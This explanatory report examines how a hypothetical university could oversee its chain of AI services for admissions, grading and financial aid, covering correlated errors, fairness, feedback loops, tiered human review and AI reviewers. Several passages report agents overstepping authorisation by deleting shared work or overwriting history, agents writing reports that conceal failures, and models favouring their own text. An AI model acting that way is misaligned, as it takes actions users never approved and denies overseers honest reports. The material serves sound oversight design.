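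For example, suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If only ten of those questions are the same and the models give the same wrong answer to six, they agree on 60% of their joint errors, and both are wrong on 1% of all questions. If they get the same 100 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 60, they still agree on 60%, but both are wrong on 10% of all questions. The measure is useless for a check that can only pass or stop an application, because two readers that both miss a forged reference have always made the same mistake.

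*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has more direct evidence on joint errors. It examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such questions would be far below one, even if each model had been wrong on 70% of the questions.

Some of this overlap has innocent causes. Some questions are hard for most models, just as an unclear transcript is hard for most people. All 37 models also chose the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. The paper attributes these cases to flaws in the test, so when nearly all models agree, they may be right even if the official answer differs.

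In the part of their study closest to admissions, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and compared each model's ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a researcher rated a résumé unusually high or low, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

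### What happens when one model sees another's answer?

Models' answers become even less independent when each model is given the others' answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This improved accuracy on average, but the copies sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

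In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang tested conformity more directly by showing models wrong answers that other agents had supposedly given. The models tended to adopt these answers, and how often they did so depended on the size of the majority. Both studies used older models on reasoning problems, so the rates may differ for current models and for university work. In a less controlled example, AI Village agents spent days looking for a mailing list that didn't exist.

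People's judgments can also influence one another. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on conference reviewers, who can read one another's reviews before settling their ratings. Between 75% and 81% of reviews did not change, but other reviewers' influence tended to move ratings towards consensus.

Eastmere's application reader receives the AI-text detector's score along with the essay. If both services treat an essay as suspect, an officer might count two opinions when there is only one. Two services separately making the same mistake is a different problem, but it would look the same on the officer's screen. A simple precaution is to record each service's judgment before it receives the other's.

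### Can fair stages make an unfair process?

Universities also check services for fairness one at a time. A common rough test is the four-fifths rule, from US federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

The rule does not bind Eastmere, but suppose the university uses it anyway. There are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and three different offices screen them in turn. Each stage lets through 80% of group A and 68% of group B, so group B's pass rate at each stage is 85% of group A's.

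| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B's rate as a share of A's, this stage | B's rate as a share of A's, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the entry requirements | 800 | 680 | 85% | 85% |
| Receives an offer | 640 | 462 | 85% | 72% |
| Receives enough aid to enrol | 512 | 314 | 85% | 61% |

Each office passes the test on its own, but the combined process fails it after two stages. After three stages, a member of group B is 61% as likely as a member of group A to get through.

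In real admissions, the ratios may change from one stage to the next. If the first stage is too strict with group B, the members who get through may be stronger than average and do better later, which would narrow the gap. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should look at the whole selection process first and examine its parts if the overall result shows a problem. To do that at Eastmere, somebody would have to combine records from the registry, the admissions office and the aid office.

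Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved more general results, mostly using a different definition of fairness. Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances. For each decision, somebody first specifies how different two people, u and v, are for that purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between their chances of success, p(u) and p(v), must then be no larger than that number:

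|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose this definition allows two applicants' chances to differ by up to 20 percentage points for admission, for financial aid and for getting both. One has a 90% chance of admission and a 90% chance of aid, and the other has a 70% chance of each. Each decision is fair by this definition. But if the two decisions are independent, the applicants' chances of getting both are 81% and 49%, a difference of 32 percentage points, which is more than the definition allows.

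Suppose two people differ for the purposes of at least two of the decisions, and differ no more for the overall result than for either of those two. Dwork and Ilvento's theorem proves that one can then always construct a set of individually fair decisions that makes an unfair whole, but not that every such set is unfair. If the applicants' chances at each stage were 30% and 10%, their chances of getting through both would be 9% and 1%, well within the limit. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that seem unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system, so testing the parts alone can make a fair system look unfair as well as an unfair one look fair.

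The definition's most demanding assumption is that someone can say how similar two people are. Dwork and Ilvento imagine ten equally qualified students who are admitted to a university. The aid office has limited money, so it gives each student the same chance of a full package, say 50%. Two of the students can attend without aid because they have family money or a private scholarship, but the other eight have only a 50% chance of attending. Whether this result is fair depends on whether only academic qualifications should count, and at most universities neither the admissions office nor the aid office has the job of deciding that.

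Dwork and Ilvento extend their results to measures that compare groups, and warn that these measures can miss a smaller group. In one of their examples, advertisers show job advertisements to men and women equally often but rarely to mothers.

### What happens when AI reads what AI wrote?

Many applicants now write with the same kinds of model that score their applications. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that models choosing between items such as goods for sale favoured descriptions written by AI over those written by people. If a model that scores applications has a similar preference, part of an applicant's score depends on how they wrote their essay rather than on what it contains.

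The largest estimates come from hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between their own summary and the original.

After adjustment for measures of writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so at 82% a model would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human-written one about 9 times.

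The effect on shortlists was smaller. Xu and colleagues simulated a competition among five candidates, each with a human-written and an AI-written version of the same résumé, and had the model choose four of the ten résumés. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

Better writing may explain some of the preference for the AI versions, but probably not all of it. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), expert raters from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, gave AI-written essays average scores between 4 and 5 out of 6 without knowing who had written them. But Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries, and all three models they tested this way still chose their own summaries in cases where those people preferred the human-written one.

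Judgments also depend on the scoring method. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) tested scoring software on 18,460 essays. Software built on newer language models scored GPT-written essays 10–15% higher on average than human ones, while older kinds of software scored the human essays considerably higher. Differences in quality alone cannot explain these opposite results, since the essays were the same.

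Sharma and colleagues' study of real conference reviews is the best evidence that the problem may be smaller than it looks. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, and used word patterns to estimate which texts had substantial AI help. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, rating them 0.63 points higher on a ten-point scale than other reviews did, compared with 0.25 points higher for human-written papers.

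The gap nearly disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews then rated human-written papers 0.24 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. That 0.10-point difference could be due to chance. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. However, one of their analyses still found some favouritism for papers of middling quality, and people decided the final ratings. The study therefore does not rule out a stronger preference in a service that scores applications by itself.

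Even if every applicant uses AI, the choice of model may matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters on a ten-point scale. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured model's letters 0.45 points above their own average for the same candidate. They scored letters from the least favoured model, a small one that people can run free on a laptop, 0.53 points below that average.

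With the candidate's CV added, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The strongest preference any model then had for its own letters was 0.22 points, and one model had almost none.

These differences can keep a few people off a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split each set of 50 candidates into a stronger and a weaker half, using each evaluator's scores for the CVs alone. They then gave the two halves letters written by different models. In the worst combination, 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half because of which model wrote the letters. About two of the 25 fell out anyway when everybody used the same model, because scores vary a little. The researchers assigned candidates to jobs they had never applied for, so the effect on real applicants may differ.

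Differences in access to AI could turn this into a disadvantage for poorer applicants. *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) describes applicants who face a different AI policy at each college. Anderson teaches writing to low-income students who are the first in their families to apply to university. The Common App, the application form many American colleges share, treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges allow AI help. A College Board study cited by Anderson found that private schools are more than twice as likely as public schools to both permit AI use and have a policy on it.

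At Eastmere, the application reader might reward an AI-written essay for its style and then penalise it for its AI-text detector score. An applicant who used AI and edited the result carefully could gain from the style, escape the penalty, and do better than one who wrote without AI or one who copied a chatbot's draft unchanged. An officer who sees only the final score cannot separate these effects.

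### Feedback loops

An institution may train or judge a service on outcomes that the service helped produce. Joana's early-alert score seemed correct partly because it had led to a lighter course load, which slowed her progress. Conversely, if the model correctly identifies a student in trouble and an adviser helps her pass, the prediction will look like a false alarm.

Suppose Eastmere's integrity office can investigate 400 essays a year, and 5% of the essays in both engineering and history break the rules on AI use. In the first year, the detector sends the office 300 engineering essays and 100 history essays. The office confirms 15 cases in engineering and five in history. If Eastmere divides the next year's investigations in proportion to confirmed cases, it will again investigate 300 engineering essays and 100 history essays. Every year, the records will seem to confirm that engineering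 students break the rules more often.

A small real difference in rule-breaking would produce a growing gap in investigations. If 6% of engineering essays and 5% of history essays broke the rules, and the office began by investigating 200 of each, it would investigate about 344 engineering essays and 56 history essays after ten annual adjustments. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) analyse the same mechanism and show mathematically that police who patrol wherever earlier patrols recorded crime can end up almost entirely in one district, even if its crime rate is only slightly higher.

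Checking some essays at random in every department would provide evidence that the detector has not influenced. But if 5% of essays contain violations, 40 random essays would include only about two, so Eastmere would need several years of results to compare departments. Some students would also have to explain essays that nobody had reason to suspect.

This problem is harder in admissions, because the university never learns how rejected applicants would have done. If the application reader undervalues applicants from one kind of school, few of them enrol, and the next version has little evidence to correct the mistake. Admitting a few borderline applicants by lottery would help, although many universities would be reluctant to do it.

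Applicants may also adapt their writing. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench the style of whichever model employers use, but they did not measure this. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) studies how AI help makes essays more alike in structure, and reviews an earlier finding that AI essay scoring favours GPT-written text. These effects could create a loop in which applicants copy the favoured style and a university trains its next AI reader on the essays of those it admitted. There are no good measurements of such a loop at a university.

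### Would using different models help?

Using models from different companies can reduce correlated errors but may not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When all 20 used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer used a different model, the share was about 20%. If the employers' choices had been independent, it would have been 0.3%.

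So using different models helped a great deal, but the judgments were still far from independent. Some agreement is appropriate, since everyone should reject an applicant who is plainly unsuitable.

Models from different companies can also have the same bias. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba on student work. Both gave essays lower marks for informal or non-native phrasing. If Eastmere used both models and sent lecturers only the essays on which the models disagreed, lecturers might never see the essays that both had marked down unfairly.

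Xu and colleagues had the model under test vote with two small models that showed little self-preference. GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to 30%, and the other two models they tested improved by similar amounts. A 30% preference still means choosing the AI's summary 65 times in 100. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text reduced its preference only to 61%. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the three models together chose better résumés.

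There is often a trade-off between accuracy and independence. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, employers collectively hired the best applicants when they used the newest and most accurate models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

A less accurate check can be the better choice if it is more independent. If Eastmere's old reader misses 10% of faulty applications and the new one misses half of those, 5% get past both. If the second reader instead missed 30% of faulty applications, but independently of the first, only 3% would get past both. However, this reader might also stop many more sound applications and send them to officers who have about 65 seconds for each.

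Giving the second check different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, evaluators often agreed about which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. When they also had the CV, the correlation fell to 0.27, while their agreement about the candidates stayed above 0.9. At Eastmere, a second reader could compare the application with the school's own records instead of scoring the same essay again. A phone call to the school would probably expose a forged reference that might convince any number of models.

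## Which decisions should go to a person, and can AI check the rest?

Eastmere's staff could phone a school about a few doubtful references each week, but not about every application. Any careful review can cover only some cases, so the university has to choose which ones. Some people would object that a person should judge every decision with serious consequences for a student.

### The case for a person in every consequential decision

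If a person at Eastmere rejects an applicant, fails a student or cuts a grant, those affected can ask that person for reasons. The university can also discipline someone who decided carelessly, which it can't do with software.

The student can also appeal, which requires somebody who will listen to new facts and has the power to change the result. EU data-protection law guarantees this in some cases. If a university let software decide and kept its staff for appeals, the staff would correct only the errors that students notice and dislike. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes an exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, after which students could inspect the marking and dispute it. Only about a third did, and very few errors came to light.

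Staff also have knowledge that the system lacks. The teaching assistants who marked the ETH exam often gave partial credit for a serious attempt that ended in a wrong answer. They usually gave full credit when a student used the right method on a wrong number from an earlier part. Cvengros and Kortemeyer think it would be impractical to write every such case into the marking scheme. At Eastmere, an adviser may know that a student's marks fell in the month her father died, which none of the eight services has on record.

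### The approver who takes the blame

All of this assumes that the person really decides. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened, while the system and the company behind it escape much of the criticism.

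Eastmere's financial-aid officer is in this position. The officer signed Joana's reduced award after about 65 seconds, too little time to trace the reduction to a German grade. If Joana complains, the university can point to the signature. She can take her complaint to the officer, but the officer knows only what the services reported. The signature may even delay discovery of the fault by making the case look like one officer's mistake.

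This is a good objection to nominal approval, but not to human judgment. A person can answer for a decision only if they have time to examine it, access to the original documents and the freedom to say no. Eastmere's three reviewers have time to examine properly only about a quarter of the items they receive. The case for human judgment is therefore also a reason to require fewer approvals.

### Sorting decisions by risk

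Tiered review sorts decisions into levels, each with its own kind of check. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. People would still review actions that have a large impact, are irreversible, affect outsiders or are new to the system, and those it is uncertain about.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple rule for when an agent should ask a person:

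Escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated probability that the agent will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable probability, and B is the most the agent may spend on its own. Suppose Eastmere sets τ at 90% and B at €200 for its financial-aid agent. The agent can then make a €150 change to an award if p is 95%, but a €1,000 cut goes to an officer whatever the value of p.

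The weak point is p. The application reader would have been quite confident about Joana's 2.3 because nothing in the record looked odd. A test for novelty avoids this problem if it doesn't rely on the service's own confidence. For example, Eastmere could escalate every transcript from a grading system it has never tested the evaluator on.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a list of forbidden actions. Software blocks anything on that list, so nobody can approve a forbidden action by clicking too quickly. It allows anything on a list of safe actions and sends the rest to a person. The framework sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. According to the paper, very broad categories stop too many safe actions, while very narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain.

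### Tiers for the eight services

The table shows how Eastmere might sort a busy week's 6,000 items. The numbers are invented.

| Service | Items | What goes to a person | Items sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript evaluator | 1,200 | Unfamiliar grading systems, missing fields, refused credits | 150 |
| AI-text detector | 900 | Every possible misconduct case, with evidence other than the score | 40 |
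| Application reader | 700 | Rejections, borderline scores, unusual backgrounds | 300 |
| Grading assistant | 2,000 | Fails and marks near a grade boundary, in work that counts | 350 |
| Early-alert model | 600 | High-risk labels that would change a student's options | 60 |
| Advising chatbot | 300 | Plan changes that delay graduation or affect funding | 70 |
| Financial-aid agent | 250 | Holds, cuts, and letters to anyone except the student | 130 |
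| Research-ethics pre-screener | 50 | Recommendations of quick review for studies on people | 40 |
| Total | 6,000 | | 1,140 |

That is 19% of the items, below the cap of 1,296 that Eastmere's three reviewers could handle with some time to spare. They could use the other 156 reviews to check a random sample of the 4,860 items that no person would otherwise see. Without such a sample, Eastmere would not find out what errors the lower tier contains. The university would also need legal advice before letting favourable marks or offers take effect without human review, because EU rules on solely automated decisions may apply.

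Tiers should make errors easier to find. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 items contain a serious error and the tiers send 40 of the 60 to people. Reviewers would then find an error in about one of every 29 items they see, instead of one in 100, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. The other 20 would go through, and a weekly random sample of 156 items would include fewer than one of them on average.

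The remaining cases are also harder to review, because the tiers have removed most of the easy ones that kept the average at four minutes. If the remaining cases take eight minutes each, 1,140 of them need 152 hours, and Eastmere needs five reviewers instead of three. That is still fewer than the 12 it would need to review everything at four minutes each.

Under these tiers, three parts of Joana's case would go to a person: her German transcript, the cut to her grant and the letter to her father. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also puts messages to outsiders in its highest tier, along with payments and deletions. An officer who read the letter would probably notice that it discussed her health.

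Escalating a decision to a person isn't enough. A credit officer had already checked the transcript and missed the problem. The officer needed a prompt to check which grading scale the 2.3 came from. *Authorization Architectures* similarly criticizes prompts that offer only a choice of whether to allow an action, because they hide what the person is agreeing to.

### Who sets the tiers?

People can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of 125 agent actions safe, and the cautious one judged 45 safe. Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. Real people might differ less or more than these simulated reviewers did.

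The tiers also depend on how bad one thinks each kind of error is. Turan counts letting through an action that the guard should have blocked as 50 times worse than an unnecessary escalation. At that ratio, it is worth escalating any action with more than a 2% chance of being one the guard should block, because 50 × 2% = 1. With a ratio of 10, the threshold would be 10%. Before Turan allowed for reviewer fatigue, the best policy by this measure was to escalate almost all of these hard cases.

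Turan simply chose the 50, and Eastmere would have to choose a number too. An admissions manager with a backlog has a reason to prefer a low ratio, while a wrongly rejected applicant would want a high one. So the office whose queue gets shorter should not set the tiers alone. The AI committee could set them with students and the staff who do the reviews, and publish them so that students know which decisions a person made.

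The committee would have to sort decisions rather than products. St. Thomas's four tiers classify AI tools by what they can do, but one tool may need different checks for different tasks. Eastmere's grading assistant, for example, both comments on practice essays and proposes final marks.

### Small decisions that add up

Suppose the financial-aid agent is allowed to change an award by up to €200 without asking an officer. Over a year, it cuts one student's award by €150 six times. The student loses €900, and no officer has looked at his file. Similarly, suppose the chatbot is allowed to postpone one course at a time. Each change can be reversed until registration closes, but after several postponements the student may graduate a year late.

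*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the software coordinating agents should request a review when it detects a pattern across the whole workflow, such as accumulating cost. At Eastmere, the software could keep a running total of the financial-aid agent's cuts to each student's aid. The second €150 cut would bring the total to €300 and send the case to an officer.

A running total is harder to keep when the harm comes from several services, because none of them has all the figures. It also misses small errors spread over many people. If the grading assistant takes one mark off every essay with non-native phrasing, no student's total will look unusual.

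### Tests of partial review in grading

Cvengros and Kortemeyer tested whether a university could safely accept some AI marks and send the rest to people. An OpenAI model from 2025 marked the handwritten chemistry exams of 296 ETH students, a total of 13,616 answers. Teaching assistants marked the same exams in the usual way, and only their marks counted.

Earlier work suggested that AI marks right answers as wrong more often than the reverse. Cvengros and Kortemeyer therefore accepted only AI marks that were high enough and treated lower ones as doubtful. The last two columns compare the accepted marks with the teaching assistants' marks.

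| Lowest AI mark accepted | Share of answers accepted | AI mark was lower | AI mark was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mark | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| Half marks | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| Full marks | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The 0% follows from the rule, because an AI that gives full marks can't be stricter than a teaching assistant. The real test is the 20%, the share of accepted answers that got more credit than a teaching assistant had given. The average excess was 0.12 points per accepted answer. About 12 of the 46 answers in each exam would be accepted, which adds roughly 1.5 points out of 60 to a typical student's total.

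Grading errors that favour one student can harm others. Universities in German-speaking countries often set grade boundaries after looking at everyone's scores, so an undeserved point for one student may raise the boundary for another.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer also tried a statistical filter. It estimates the mark each student should get on each question, p, from the student's overall ability and the question's difficulty. It then compares p with the AI's mark, s, where both are fractions of the available points:

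Risk = |s − p|

With a limit of 0.5, the filter accepted 85% of the AI's marks. The students' total scores came closer to the human totals than they had without a filter, but the share of individual marks that matched exactly stayed at 64%.

This filter could also be unfair to weaker students. Suppose two students each answer a question correctly, but the AI wrongly gives both zero. If the first student was expected to get 90% of the points, the risk is 0.9 and a person checks the mark. If the second was expected to get 40%, the risk is 0.4, so nobody checks the mark and the zero stands.

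A simpler filter sends all answers to certain types of question to people. The AI did worse than chance on a question that required students to draw lines in a graph, and much better on written answers and chemical equations. An instructor can apply this filter without statistics and explain it to students.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate that having teaching assistants mark the 296 exams cost about $2,250. If people marked only half of the answers, the total would be about $1,225, including $100 for the AI. But scanning the exams took senior staff time worth $1,400, more than the roughly $1,025 saved. Departments that already scan their exams would avoid this cost.

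In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) tested whether large differences between repeated AI marks could show which answers might need a person's attention. GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times in six short tests from two mathematics courses at a Brussels university. They found no threshold that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation, so people checked every mark.

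Even with full checking, grading took 23% less time than marking by hand, but the timing test involved only six graders and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%. About 3% of the comparisons between a person and the AI showed larger differences than any between two people. A partial review would need to find those marks, and inconsistency in the model's own grading was not a reliable guide to them.

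### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In the large Swedish trial, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low- or intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out an increase of 20%, the trial's preset limit. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

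A person still read every scan in that trial. The AI helped decide which scans a second person should also read, but it also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the sorting alone may not explain the better results. Eastmere could copy the sorting by giving most essays one human marker and borderline ones two, but it doesn't have enough markers to do so.

A Spanish study went further and let the software clear low-risk scans by itself. Among the 31,301 women in the study, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. For every 1,000 women, the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3, and the number of women called back for more tests rose from 48 to 55. Any cancers that both approaches missed would show up only later.

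These results may not hold elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines studies of how well such software distinguishes scans with cancer from scans without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was about 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. The review therefore recommends local testing before use. A university with a filter that worked on one chemistry exam should be at least as careful, and test it on other exams before using it there.

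### How an AI reviewer works

Eastmere's tiers leave 4,860 items a week without a person's approval, and another AI could check them. The best-documented example of this kind of check is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic designed to replace most of the coding agent's permission prompts.

Some actions, such as reading and searching files or making edits inside the project's own folder, go ahead without a check by an AI reviewer. The user can inspect those edits later. Users can also add narrow rules of their own. Everything else, such as a shell command, goes to an AI model for a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block the action, the same model examines it again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

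The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and for 52 real cases of overreach. In each case, the agent tried something dangerous the user had not authorised, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to clean up.

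| Check | False-alarm rate (10,000 actions) | Miss rate (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check made the reviewer more lenient, cutting false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions but letting through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

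If the false-alarm rates were the same at Eastmere, the fast filter would wrongly stop about 413 of the 4,860 items each week, and the two checks together about 19. Eastmere has only 156 reviews to spare, too few to handle the fast filter's false alarms, so it would have to use the slower check and accept the higher miss rate.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not given permission to overwrite its history. A student who asks Eastmere's chatbot to fix a timetable clash has not agreed to drop a course.

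### Does it do better than people in real use?

The classifier did far better than people in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but the setting was artificial. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model rated how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

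In auto mode, 2.4% of flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% with manual approval. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, auto mode's rate would look lower even if it prevented nothing.

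Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. Few people seem to do that, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

### What carries over to grades and admissions?

Auto mode mostly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Universities have many similar questions, such as whether an officer approved a hold, whether a letter to a parent mentions a student's health, and whether a student agreed to a change of plan. An AI reviewer could probably help answer these after local testing, but ordinary software is more reliable when a simple rule is enough, such as checking that a document is on file.

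An AI reviewer will find it harder to judge whether an essay deserves 58 or 64 than to recognize that a command to delete a database is dangerous. A wrong mark looks like any other, so the reviewer would have to grade the essay again and may well repeat the first model's mistakes.

A miss rate is also hard to measure when people disagree about the right answer. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six AI systems mark about 28 discrete-mathematics exams, once with strict instructions and once with more generous rules for partial credit. The generous rules brought every system's marks closer to the human ones, but the correlation between one system's total scores and the human totals was lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.58 under the strict rules. The sample is small, but the marks clearly depended on what the instructor wanted to reward,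 and someone has to settle that before anyone can count the AI's errors.

Turan points out that where the truth eventually comes out, as with bank fraud, an institution can test people and AI against it and use whichever does better. Eastmere can do this for transcripts, since two careful people can establish what a transcript says, but not for essay marks or ethics recommendations.

A fairer standard for marks is how much two people differ when they grade the same work separately. When graders in Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' study did not see the AI's marks, two graders typically differed by one point in ten, and they differed from the AI by about as much. That is a good result, but it comes from short mathematics answers with very detailed marking rules, and a history essay leaves much more room for disagreement.

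Doctors eventually diagnose most of the cancers that screening missed, but a university doesn't find out which applicants it was wrong to reject. Applicants also have a strong motive to influence the result, and people who try to fool an AI reviewer sometimes succeed.

For these reasons, Eastmere could let an AI reviewer stop a mark or a rejection and send it to a person, but not replace it with its own decision. A false alarm would take an officer several minutes to resolve. If the reviewer missed an error, the student would be no worse off than without the reviewer, provided staff did not check less carefully because of it.

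## How can an institution monitor its AI services as one system?

System-level monitoring means watching the combined behaviour and outcomes of all the services, not each output separately. An AI reviewer that checks one output at a time would probably pass Joana's reduced grant, since €2,000 is the right amount for a student taking 40 credits. To find the mistake, somebody has to trace her case back through the early-alert model and the application reader to a German grade that was missing its scale.

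Reid and colleagues recommend most of the components needed to monitor AI services as one system. Their recommendations draw on engineering practice and research on agents, but no university seems to have published a test of the whole set.

### An owner for each service and a map of the handoffs

Eastmere's inventory would list each service's purpose, current version and owner, and the records it can change. The owner is a named member of staff, not an office or a vendor. Reid and colleagues would link each agent's own account to a person who answers for its configuration and behaviour. If the financial-aid agent changed a record at 3am, staff could then use the log to trace the change to that person.

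Eastmere would also need an owner for the whole path from application to grant. Otherwise, all eight owners could truthfully report that their own service was working while Joana lost €1,000. The registrar could take this job.

The map shows which services read output from which others, so it can be used to trace how far a mistake can travel. Across Eastmere's 13 handoffs, a fault in the transcript evaluator can reach four of the other seven services, and a fault in the AI-text detector can reach six.

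Offices may forget to declare a handoff or may add one later, so it is safer to build the map from records of what the services send one another. Even that map would miss a handoff where an adviser reads a risk level on one screen and types it into another.

### One case number for each student

The transcript evaluator may file Joana's records under an application number, the grading assistant under an exam number, and the financial-aid agent under a payment reference. A shared case number lets the registrar put all the entries in order. Each entry should record the service and its version, the data it used and their source, the output, the time, and who approved the output.

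With such a log, tracing Joana's award back to a 2.3 with no scale might take a few minutes. Once the registrar knows about the missing scale, they could also search forwards, listing every student with a foreign transcript and every later decision that used their grades. If that search finds 37 more students, Eastmere can correct their records without waiting for them to complain.

The log has to record what the services received and produced. An agent's own explanation is not a good substitute because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions or write reports that conceal failures.

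In a November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot writes that the organisation that must explain a decision in the EU often lacks the evidence to reconstruct it. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for a university. For example, the error in Joana's grade occurs when she applies, but she may not question her grant until she fails an exam more than a year later.

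### Outcomes for the whole path

Each service can score well on its own measures while students get bad results. Eastmere therefore needs to measure the final results for students. One measure is how often a student's award matches the one a careful officer would have made from the original documents. Another is whether similar applicants from different groups are about equally likely to enrol. A third is how many decisions the university later reverses, on appeal or informally.

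Some obvious measures would mislead the registrar. Joana's low marks made the early-alert model look accurate, and appeals reveal only the errors that students notice and dispute. So Eastmere also needs audits, in which somebody works out the correct result of a finished case from the original documents before looking at what the services did.

### How many cases to audit

If a share p of all cases is wrong and auditors choose n cases at random, the chance that they see at least one wrong case is:

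1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make that chance 95%, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Eastmere must audit 299 cases if 1% are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers.

If reviewing one case takes 20 minutes, an audit of 299 cases takes about 100 hours, which Eastmere could probably manage once a term. The larger audit would take about 1,000 hours, or 28 weeks of one reviewer's time.

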